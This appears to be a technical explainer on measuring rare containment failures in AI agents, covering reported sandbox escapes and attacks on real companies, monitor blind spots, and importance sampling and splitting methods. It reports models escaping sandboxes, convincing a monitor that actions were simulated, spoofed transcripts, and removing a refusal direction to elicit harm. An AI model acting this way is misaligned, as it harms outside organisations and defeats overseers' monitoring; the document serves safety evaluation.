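The replica estimates P(cross | open and stuck), the chance that the agent crosses the boundary when it is open and the agent is stuck. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions behind these actions, such as an impossible task or ambiguous authorisation, arise in deployment. Suppose the boundary is open in one run in a thousand and the agent gets stuck in 2% of those runs. If it then crosses 82% of the time, as in the replica, stuck runs produce a failure in about 1 in 61,000 of all runs. If it also crosses in 2% of the open runs where it isn't stuck, those add a failure in about 1 in 51,000 of all runs. In this example, just over half of the failures come from ordinary tasks, which the replica doesn't test.

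The 82% may also be too high for the stuck case. The auditor, an automated system that ran the replica, tried to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic thinks a fixed environment would have given lower rates. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The order of the models in the replica also differed from what the incidents might suggest. Opus 4.7 produced four of the seven real failed runs, but its rate in the replica was only 22%, below that of Mythos 5.1. Its four real failures were due in large part to the evaluation it happened to be running.

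A single run can also mislead about how a model behaves after it breaks containment. In July, Anthropic reported that its internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had recognised that its target was real and stopped. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, though it wanted more tests. It later replayed the run many times from the point where the model had stopped, and the model stopped again in only about 5.5% of the replays. The original outcome may therefore have been luck.

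### What the UK institute's figure describes

In the AISI exercise, the first factor was one because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Violations occurred in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), but the rate differed widely between the seven models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of the ten runs, which leaves nine for Mythos 5. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the same figure.

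| Model | Runs | Runs with violations | Rate | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, and nobody would deploy these seven models in those proportions. Without Mythos 5, the rate would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%.

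The intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore contain less information than nine independent failures would. How much less depends on how many of them would have gone wrong without the earlier runs, and only repeating the test with no traces shared between runs could settle that.

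AISI's population was narrow in other ways too. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents attempted two cybersecurity challenges. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, so these agents were stuck in the sense used above, or thought they were. But AISI also saw violations in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, which is direct evidence that the crossing rate for agents that are not stuck is above zero. The published summary does not break down the ten runs by group.

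### One model, five rates

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

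About twenty scenarios per model are enough to reliably detect the improvement on Mythos 5. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 120,000 scenarios per model, so the two figures are effectively the same estimate of the second factor.

These rates also apply to the model, not to every product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A safeguard that blocks some actions before they take effect could give the two products different rates of containment failure, even if the model behaves identically in both.

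Anthropic had run two more simulations in September. One used coding tasks that an agent could complete only by probing or breaking a sandbox, and the other was based on a simplified version of OpenAI's incident. Together with the other tests, these simulations give five rates for Mythos 5 when it had some kind of route out.

| Setting | Event counted | Rate for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified replica of OpenAI's incident | Attack on the simulated outside company | 0% |
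| AISI's cybersecurity runs | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 21% |
| Weakened sandbox | Use of outside credentials or files | 39% |
| Coding tasks that require a crossing | Attempted crossing | 59% |
| Replica of the misconfigured exercise | Severely harmful action | 82% |

The spread comes partly from differences in the tasks and partly from differences in the events counted, since an attempted crossing is less serious than an attack on another company. A tester who multiplies the probability of an open boundary by a crossing rate for Mythos 5 can therefore get almost any answer, depending on which rate they use. The rate has to come from tasks that resemble the planned use, and it has to count the same event as the final estimate.

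The newer Mythos 5.1 scored 0% on the coding tasks but 33% in the replica of the misconfigured exercise. An outside partner also observed it exploiting a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. The 0% may well be accurate for that family of simulated coding tasks, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves in other settings.

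### Failures that nobody counted

Before the July review, there were no known failures among the 141,006 runs. By the rule of three, that many clean runs would put the failure rate below 1 in 47,000 with 95% confidence. The review then found failed runs at twice that rate. The estimate was wrong because at least six failures had already happened without being recorded, not because the formula was at fault.

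The earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the misconfiguration, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes a security researcher concerned by the apparent lack of real-time monitoring.

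Checking only a sample of transcripts reduces the sensitivity of a check, just as a weak detector does. Suppose a reviewer reads 10% of transcripts and catches 90% of the failures in them. Each failure then has a 9% chance of being recorded, and six independent failures would all go unnoticed 57% of the time. If no failures were recorded, a zero-failure bound calculated from all 141,006 runs would be about eleven times too low, because most transcripts were never read and the reviewer misses some failures in the rest.

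AISI found its incident within days, although it too relied on general security monitoring and had no monitor on the evaluation itself. The behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, when one agent's unusual data transfers over the network set off an alert, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found the rest by searching the full set of runs with automated scanning and expert review, so a count based on alerts alone would have been much lower.

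The first Anthropic search failed in a different way, because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. Before trusting a search, a developer should compare the list of transcripts searched with an independent list of the runs that took place. The wider scan was much less likely to leave out relevant transcripts, but its sensitivity is still uncertain. It found all four known incidents again, which shows with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 47% of similar incidents. At 47% sensitivity, it would miss an unknown fifth incident 53% of the time. The count of seven runs also excludes less severe violations, such as the cases Anthropic found separately in which models used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising any outside system.

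Monitors can also miss some kinds of failure more than others. Anthropic tested two existing monitors on the three incidents from July:

- An offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.
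- The auto-mode classifier, which checks an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the internal research model.

Each of the two monitors caught two of the three incidents, which is consistent with any sensitivity between 9% and 99%. They missed different incidents, so using both would have caught all three. Anthropic says that newer monitors, built to block sandbox escapes as they happen, catch these behaviours reliably.

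The offline monitor's results suggest that comparing models by detected failures can be misleading. The monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident too if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Failures are therefore more likely to be detected in a model that recognises harm than in one that explains it away, so the second model could have more failures but a lower count. Checking actions and network traffic without reading the model's reasoning would reduce this bias, although the research model's actions alone did not make the harm clear.

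Transcripts can be wrong. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed, meaning that they did not accurately record what the agents did. An evaluator who counts failures from transcripts therefore also needs records that the agent cannot alter, such as network logs kept outside its environment. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

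## Importance sampling: making failures common, then correcting for it

A replica with an open boundary makes crossings common, so the tester multiplies the measured crossing rate by the chance that a real boundary is open. *Importance sampling* extends this correction to any change that makes failures more common, including changes to the agent itself. The tester runs an altered process, called the *proposal*, and weights each failure to correct for the alteration.

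### The estimator

Write P(y) for the probability that the original agent produces the complete run y, and Q(y) for the probability that the proposal does. Let F(y) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate μ is the total probability of all the failing runs:

μ = Σ P(y) × F(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × F(y).

Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over runs of the proposal. The tester therefore draws n runs from Q and calculates

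estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ).

The ratio P/Q is the run's *weight*. If the proposal makes a failing run 1,000 times more likely, that run has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimator is *unbiased*, which means its average over many repeats of the test equals μ. This holds for any proposal that gives some probability to every failing run the original agent could produce. If a failing run is impossible under Q, the sum omits it and the estimate is too low on average.

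Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) they write. The tester passes the finished text through both models and divides one probability by the other. If the environment is unaltered, tool replies have the same probability under both models, so those probabilities cancel. The developer has the token probabilities, but an outside evaluator may not.

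The ideal proposal is the original agent restricted to the runs in which it fails:

Q*(y) = P(y) × F(y)/μ.

Every weight then equals μ, and a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula contains μ, which is what the tester wants to find. Building the ideal proposal one token at a time has the same problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it requires knowing at every token the chance that the run will eventually fail, and before the first token that chance is μ. In practice, testers look for a proposal that resembles Q*.

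### One failure in a million

Suppose the agent fails in one run in a million and the proposal fails in one run in a hundred. Suppose also that the proposal makes every failing run more likely by the same factor, 10,000, so that each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 runs the tester expects about 100 failures. If there are exactly 100, the estimate is

100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

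The importance sampling estimate has a relative error of about 10%. Naive sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision. At 20 hours per run, that is two billion agent-hours, compared with 200,000 for importance sampling.

Real proposals amplify some failing runs more than others. Yang and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. If r is the proposal's failure rate, then

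(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the failing runs, and is zero if it amplifies them all equally. In the example, D = 0 gives an error of 10%. If D is 3, the error doubles to 20%, and the tester needs four times as many runs to bring it back down. A proposal that fails more often is therefore not always better, because pushing the model harder towards failure tends to concentrate it on a few ways of failing.

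### Failures that the proposal misses

Now suppose the agent can fail in two ways. The proposal makes the first kind, which we call amplified failures, occur in one run in a hundred. These account for 10% of the true failure rate. The other 90% comes from hidden failures, which the proposal leaves as rare as before.

In 10,000 runs there are about 100 amplified failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000. If these are the only failures, the estimate is about 1 in ten million, ten times lower than the true rate of one in a million. A hidden failure turns up in only 0.9% of such tests, but it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The average over all tests equals the true rate, so the estimator is unbiased, but 99.1% of tests give the low estimate.

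Nothing in their data would warn them. The calculated relative error is 10%, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 in ten million and excludes the truth. The most common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted failures that would carry the same information. Here all 100 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100, the best possible value. A second check is that the weights of all runs, failed or not, should average 1. The hidden failures have a total probability of 9 in ten million, so leaving them out hardly changes that average.

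The effective sample size measures only how similar the weights of the observed failures are. A low value means that a few runs dominate the estimate, but Yang and colleagues show that the value can stay high while unsampled failures make D arbitrarily large.

A *defensive mixture* gives partial protection. At the start of each run, the tester uses the original agent with probability λ and the proposal otherwise. The weight becomes

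P / (λP + (1 − λ)Q),

which can never exceed 1/λ. If λ is 10%, no weight is above 10, and every failure that is possible for the original agent is possible in the test. But possible failures can still be too rare to appear. If the proposal never produced the hidden failures at all, a mixture of 10,000 runs would include about 1,000 ordinary ones, and a hidden failure would turn up in only 0.09% of tests. For any kind of failure that the proposal doesn't amplify, the tester is left with the rule of three on those 1,000 ordinary runs, a bound of 0.3%.

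The tester needs evidence from outside the sample to find out about hidden failures. Several proposals built in different ways are less likely to all miss the same failures, and a large disagreement between their estimates is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the proposals may still all miss the same failures.

### Searching for rare inputs

Early work on language models looked for unusual inputs rather than unusual outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used models with one, two or four layers that always chose their most likely next token. The only randomness came from the input, a string of about 20 to 35 tokens drawn independently from a simple distribution such as Spanish words or hexadecimal characters. The rare event was the model choosing one particular target token.

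The researchers first ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose target outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 model calls, so few that naive sampling would probably not produce the target even once. They built the proposal distribution with two methods. The first measured how much each possible input token raised the target's score, then made the helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk towards high-scoring inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that worked together. The first method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

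Both importance sampling methods beat naive sampling, and both beat methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity without finding any failures. Wu and Hilton measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth, so they did not report whether the methods needed fewer samples. They also rescaled each method's estimates using targets whose true probabilities they knew, which a tester facing an unknown rate cannot do.

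They note that importance sampling depends on finding failures. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash function as random.

Kim and colleagues also varied the inputs, using school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They built their proposal with the *cross-entropy method*, which learns from the failures it has already seen:

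1. Start with every value of each name and number equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems and keep those that the model gets wrong.
3. Weight these failures back to the original distribution, then move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards the values that appear in them.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix the result with the original distribution, draw the final sample, and weight the failures.

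A failure meant that the most common of several answers to the same problem was wrong. The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template in which one number accounted for 81% of failures. With 16 answers per problem, naive sampling needed 156 times as many problems as this method to reach the same precision. With four answers, the method gained almost nothing on the same template, because random slips made up more of the failures. In all other settings, the method reduced the number of problems needed by a factor of at most about 17, and in several it barely helped.

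Raising the share of ordinary problems in the defensive mixture from 10% to 50% cut the best gain from 156 to 83. This is usually worthwhile, since it reduces the largest possible weight from 10 to 2.

Despite the "five-nines" (99.999%) in the title, the rates that Kim and colleagues estimated precisely were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Where a model made no mistakes in a million problems, they could give only an upper bound of 5.3 in a million. If a batch contains no failures, step 3 leaves the proposal unchanged. A developer whose agent has never left its sandbox would also start with no failures to learn from.

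### Steering the model towards failure

An agent can also fail on a task it usually handles safely, because it chooses tokens partly at random. To estimate how often this happens, the tester keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often five small open models give harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always picked the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

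To build the proposal, the researchers compared the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and removing part of it makes the model comply more often. They adjusted three settings: how much of the direction to remove, how much to mix the altered model with the original at each token, and after how many tokens to switch back to the original. They chose these settings with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the questions. They then drew 500 or 1,000 answers per question and weighted the harmful ones.

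The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and matched the results from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 samples are a weak check on estimates of rare events. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, they contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left out questions where the ordinary samples contained none. The evidence therefore supports the method down to rates of about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which nobody has checked by direct counting.

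The estimates also varied greatly with wording. For one question, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 in ten million to 28%. A very precise estimate for one task description may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate under a slightly different one.

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to set up the proposal. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal with a separate signal that can guide it before any failure occurs. They call the method *iterative unalignment*:

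1. Add a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model.
2. Generate 128 outputs from the copy.
3. Adjust the new weights to raise the signal, with a penalty for departing from the original model at each token.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is too low, and relax it if it is high.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds, then freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs and weight the failures.

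In the main test, a failure meant that a chosen token appeared in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. This failure is artificial, but its true probability is easy to calculate because the model computes the token's probability at each position of every ordinary output. Yang and colleagues could so check estimates of probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

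For 50-token outputs from the smaller model and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeats, while naive sampling needed 92 million. The method reduced computing time about 950-fold, counting the time spent training the proposal. A factor of ten is a loose standard, but it is enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion.

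The savings shrank for more complicated events. When three chosen tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving in computing time was 11-fold, for a version of the event that occurred in about 4 in a million outputs. For a version that occurred in 1 in 150 outputs, naive sampling took about 150 times less computing time, because training the proposal took far longer than sampling until the event occurred.

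The signal also has to cover every way of failing. Yang and colleagues found that a signal that is too broad mainly wastes samples, but one that ignores some failures misses them, and the penalty cannot recover them. They suggest using a necessary condition of the failure. For example, if the failure is a destructive command issued with elevated permissions, the signal could reward any destructive command. A developer estimating containment failures could similarly reward any attempt to act outside the task's scope, but would have to turn this into a score usable in training.

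### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have an earlier or less safe version of the same model, in which failures are common. In a forum post from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri used such a pair of models to avoid importance weights. They blended the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that had lost its tendency to refuse. Starting close to the original, they increased the unsafe version's share in small steps until the blend complied with a harmful request in at least half of its responses. They then measured the compliance rate at several blends between that one and the original, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extended the line to the original model to estimate its rate.

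The post's headline result, a 30-fold reduction in responses, describes how well the method sorted prompts, not how accurately it estimated rates. The model had never complied with any of these prompts in 100 attempts, and the task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The method sorted them as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the unsafe model alone as the proposal, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights.

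*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) combines extrapolation and importance sampling in one test. The researchers fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then measured how often it still wrote insecure code.

*Amplify.* For each token, they subtracted the log-probability after fine-tuning from the log-probability before it, multiplied the result by α, and added that to the log-probability before fine-tuning. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Raising α above 0 moves past the earlier model, further from the fine-tuned one, until failures are common.

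The straight-line relationship breaks down once nearly every output fails. To choose α without judging any outputs, the researchers generated 128 at each of several values of α and measured how far the altered model had moved from the earlier one. The shape of the curve of distance against α indicates roughly where the relationship stops being straight.

*Estimate.* They judged about 1,000 outputs at the chosen α. In their main example, α was 4.5 and 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures. Each failure also provides information about the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing outputs, so

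slope of log(failure rate) = average, over the failures, of the slope of log(probability of that output).

The token probabilities give the right-hand side, so one batch provides both a point on the line and its slope. The extrapolation is sensitive to that slope. A rate of 12% at α = 4.5 would become 3.2 in 100,000 at α = −1 if the slope were 1.5, but a third of that if it were 1.7.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each short-expression test took about 3,600 generated outputs, about 1,000 of which needed judging. Measuring the lowest rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of outputs.

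Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance-sampling weights to the same batches, which provides a rare test of the missed-failure problem on real model outputs. They measured *coverage*, the share of failures in a direct sample of the target model whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch. The next table gives five of their twelve results for function bodies. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect.

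| Direct failure rate | Coverage | Importance sampling | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 72 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.94 | 1.21 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02. In the second row, a single failure with a large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the direct count. The example of hidden failures has the same two outcomes. With high coverage, importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

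Extrapolation did better when coverage was low, but its estimates were still too low by a factor of eight in one case and too high by a factor of five in another. It assumes that the line stays straight up to the target, and testers can't confirm that with data from the amplified model. They also can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because measuring it requires the direct failures they are trying to do without. Reporting both estimates is sensible, and a large gap between them is a reason to distrust both.

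### From single responses to long runs

None of these experiments tested an agent that acts, reads the result and continues. All of them used single outputs.

| Work | Output tested | Smallest rate checked | Gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One token | 1 in a billion | More accurate, no factor given |
| Kim and colleagues | Majority answer to one maths problem | About 1 in 10,000 | Up to 17 times, and 156 in one setting |
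| Angell and colleagues | One response | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 to 50 tokens | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times on average for single-token events below 1 in 10 million |
| Pernice and Aranguri | One response | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times, for sorting prompts |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | One expression or function body | A few in 100,000 | About 1,000 judged outputs instead of up to hundreds of thousands |

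Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but leave testing it to future work. Pernice and Aranguri expect their method to work on any pass-or-fail evaluation, including conversations, but tested it only on single responses.

Long runs are a serious obstacle for importance sampling because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the step weights are independent, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.01, so that each typically varies by only 10%. The mean squared weight of a run of T steps is then 1.01^T.

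We can calculate how much this worsens the estimate using the earlier proposal, under which one run in a hundred fails when the true rate is one in a million. We assume that the proposal amplifies failures evenly apart from this variation, which is unrelated to whether the run fails.

| Steps per run | Mean squared weight | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 10,000 |
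| 100 | 2.7 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 210 million |
| 1,881 | 130 million | 1.3 trillion |
| 10,000 | 10^43 | 10^47 |

Naive sampling needs 100 million runs however long each run is, so importance sampling loses its advantage after about 930 steps. The row for 1,881 steps matches the number of actions in one of Anthropic's incidents. If each token counts as a step, an agent may reach that length within a few actions.

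A tester might not notice how bad the estimate is. If the logarithms of the weights are roughly normal, the average weight after 10,000 steps is still 1, but half of all runs have a weight below 2.5 × 10^−22. The average depends on a tiny number of runs with enormous weights, which no feasible test would include, so the typical estimate is far too low. The same happens when the proposal misses a kind of failure.

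This growth can be avoided in principle, because only the weights of failing runs enter the estimate, and an ideal proposal would keep those weights equal at any length. Yang and colleagues try to approach this ideal by applying a penalty at each token, and their saving in computing time fell only from about 1,750-fold at 10 tokens to 950-fold at 50. But 50 tokens is about two sentences, so those results are little evidence of how the method would perform over thousands of actions.

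A tester can also alter less of the run, as Angell and colleagues do when they switch back to the original model partway through a response. Any step at which the proposal matches the original has a weight of exactly 1. If the proposal differs at all 10,000 steps, keeping the mean squared weight at 2.7 requires a mean square of about 1.0001 per step. If it differs at only 100, the mean square at each of those steps can be about 1.01.

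For an agent, the tester would have to alter the steps that decide whether it crosses the boundary, and may not know where they are. For example, altering the first hundred actions of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 run might not have affected whether the model turned to a real company some 1,700 actions later. Splitting doesn't need importance weights, because it copies and restarts runs of the unaltered agent.

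## Splitting: reaching a rare failure in stages

In *splitting*, the tester runs the agent normally, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, and starts new runs from the points they reached. Repeating this turns one very rare event into a series of moderately rare ones, each common enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

Kahn and Harris described the method in 1951, in work on how often particles pass through a shield. Almost every simulated particle stops inside a thick shield, so the physicist copies the few that get partway through and continues the simulation from the copies.

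### Multiplying the stages

Give every point in a run a score for how close it is to failure, and choose increasing levels of that score, with failure itself as the last. If no run can fail without passing every level, then

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it).

To estimate this product for an agent, the tester would:

1. Start 1,000 runs, and save the complete state of the agent and its environment whenever a run first reaches level 1.
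2. Record the share of runs that reached it.
3. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, using each state about equally often.
4. Repeat for each later level, then multiply the shares.

Copies of the same state diverge because the agent chooses its tokens partly at random. If the agent always picked the most likely token and nothing in the environment varied, every copy would continue in the same way and splitting would not help.

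Suppose there are six stages and a run passes each one with probability 0.1, so the failure rate is one in a million. A share p measured on N independent runs has a squared relative error of (1 − p)/(Np). For a product of independent estimates, the squared errors roughly add up. With 1,000 runs per stage,

relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)) = √0.054 = 23%.

This takes 6,000 runs, most of them shorter because they start partway through. Naive sampling needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. At 20 hours per full run, that is 370 million agent-hours, compared with at most 120,000 for splitting.

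Splitting saves more runs as failures get rarer. Estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same 23% error takes nine such stages of 1,500 runs each. The total rises from 6,000 runs to 13,500, while naive sampling would need a thousand times as many runs as it did before.

The number of copies also matters. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a paper on simulating random processes, cites a 1999 analysis in which Glasserman and colleagues recommend keeping the expected number of runs stable from level to level. When one run in ten passes each level, making ten copies of each survivor keeps the number stable. If there were 1,000 runs at the start, making 20 copies would increase the expected number to 64,000 after six levels, while making five would reduce it to about 16.

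The 23% is idealized because it treats the stages as independent. In practice, the 1,000 runs in the second stage come from about 100 parents, and by the sixth stage most runs may descend from a handful of the original ones. If something early in those original runs affects the chance of failure, all their descendants share it. The tester should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times and use the spread of the estimates as the error.

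### Choosing the levels from the data

A tester rarely knows in advance which levels one run in ten will pass. Au and Beck's *subset simulation* (2001) and Cérou and Guyader's *adaptive multilevel splitting* (2007) set the levels during the test. After each stage, the tester ranks the runs by score and sets the next level so that a chosen share, often the top tenth, passes.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used subset simulation on commercial models that they could reach only through a public interface. They estimated how often a random prompt produces an extremely long reply, so the score was simply the reply's length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens:

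1. They drew 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the replies had at least 878 tokens.
2. From those 100 prompts they made 900 new ones by small random changes, rejecting any change that took the reply below 878 tokens. The longest tenth now had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. A third stage raised the level to 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last stage, 33.5% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, from 3,700 prompts. If the samples were independent, the relative error would be 17%, and naive sampling would need about 103,000 prompts to reach the same error. The real error is larger because the samples are not independent: a slightly changed prompt often gets a similar reply.

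This rate provides little evidence about ordinary use, because the prompts were strings of random tokens and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them at the start. Eshra and colleagues used a small language model to help build the prompts, and replacing it changed some estimates for other systems by up to a factor of 100. They also warn that tied scores can bias the result. Ties would be common if an agent's score, such as the number of warning signs seen so far, had only a few possible values. The tester should then record the share that actually passed instead of assuming a tenth.

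### A score that rises before the failure

Reply length works well as a score because a reply has to pass 8,000 tokens to reach 20,000. A containment failure may not build up this way. Suppose the score tracks only the first three of the six stages in the earlier example, and the agent then fails suddenly with probability 1 in 1,000. This leaves four stages in total. With 1,000 runs in each, the last stage produces one failure on average and none 37% of the time, and the relative error rises from 23% to about 100%. If the score never changes before the failure, there are no intermediate levels to use, and splitting becomes the same as naive sampling.

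A score that covers only some routes to failure is more harmful, because the result looks precise. Suppose the score counts an agent's attempts to use forbidden resources, but 90% of failures come from agents that mistake an outside system for part of their task and never attempt anything forbidden. At a total failure rate of one in a million, the 6,000 runs would include a failure of that kind at most 0.5% of the time. Nearly every test would therefore give an estimate of about one in ten million, with a small calculated error. Importance sampling has the same problem when the proposal misses a kind of failure. With either method, the tester is left with little more than the bound from ordinary runs, which in splitting are the 1,000 runs of the first stage.

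A score that rises too late causes a similar loss. Suppose one run in 1,000 makes an early decision that leads to most of the failures, but the decision doesn't affect the score until late. The first stage contains one such run on average, and each has only a 10% chance of surviving the first cut, so about 90% of tests would lose all of them there. In the long Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied, a score based on contact with outside systems might have stayed flat until the model turned to a real company. A score based on how stuck the agent was could have risen earlier in most of Anthropic's incidents.

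The ideal score is the probability that the run will eventually fail, given everything that has happened so far. As with the ideal proposal in importance sampling, nobody can compute it directly. Yang and colleagues note that even a small model has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens. Training a predictor on ordinary runs requires examples of failure, which the tester lacks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing a property that is almost always absent with a smoothly varying substitute based on expert knowledge or a trained reward model.

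Researchers already train predictors that estimate, partway through a run, whether an agent will fail at its task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that such a predictor can look accurate across many tasks just by giving hard tasks high failure scores. A predictor that does this would be little use for splitting on one task, where the tester has to tell which runs of that task are closer to failure.

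### How much the score matters in practice

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested different scores on the same rare event. Their method, which comes from protein simulations, pauses a batch of partly written responses at fixed points and sorts them into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, however many responses the group had, and divides the group's total weight equally among them.

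Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses look promising and the other 990 do not. Each response starts with a weight of 1/1,000. If each group gets 500 continuations, a continuation of a promising response has a weight of 0.01/500, or 1 in 50,000, and a continuation of an ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/500, or about 1 in 505. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the continuations that end in failure. Because the original model writes all the text, the weights only have to account for the copying, and the tester never has to compare token probabilities under two models. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped.

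The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that a classifier judged toxic. For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples had produced only 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each test of the new method used 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated the test 40 times.

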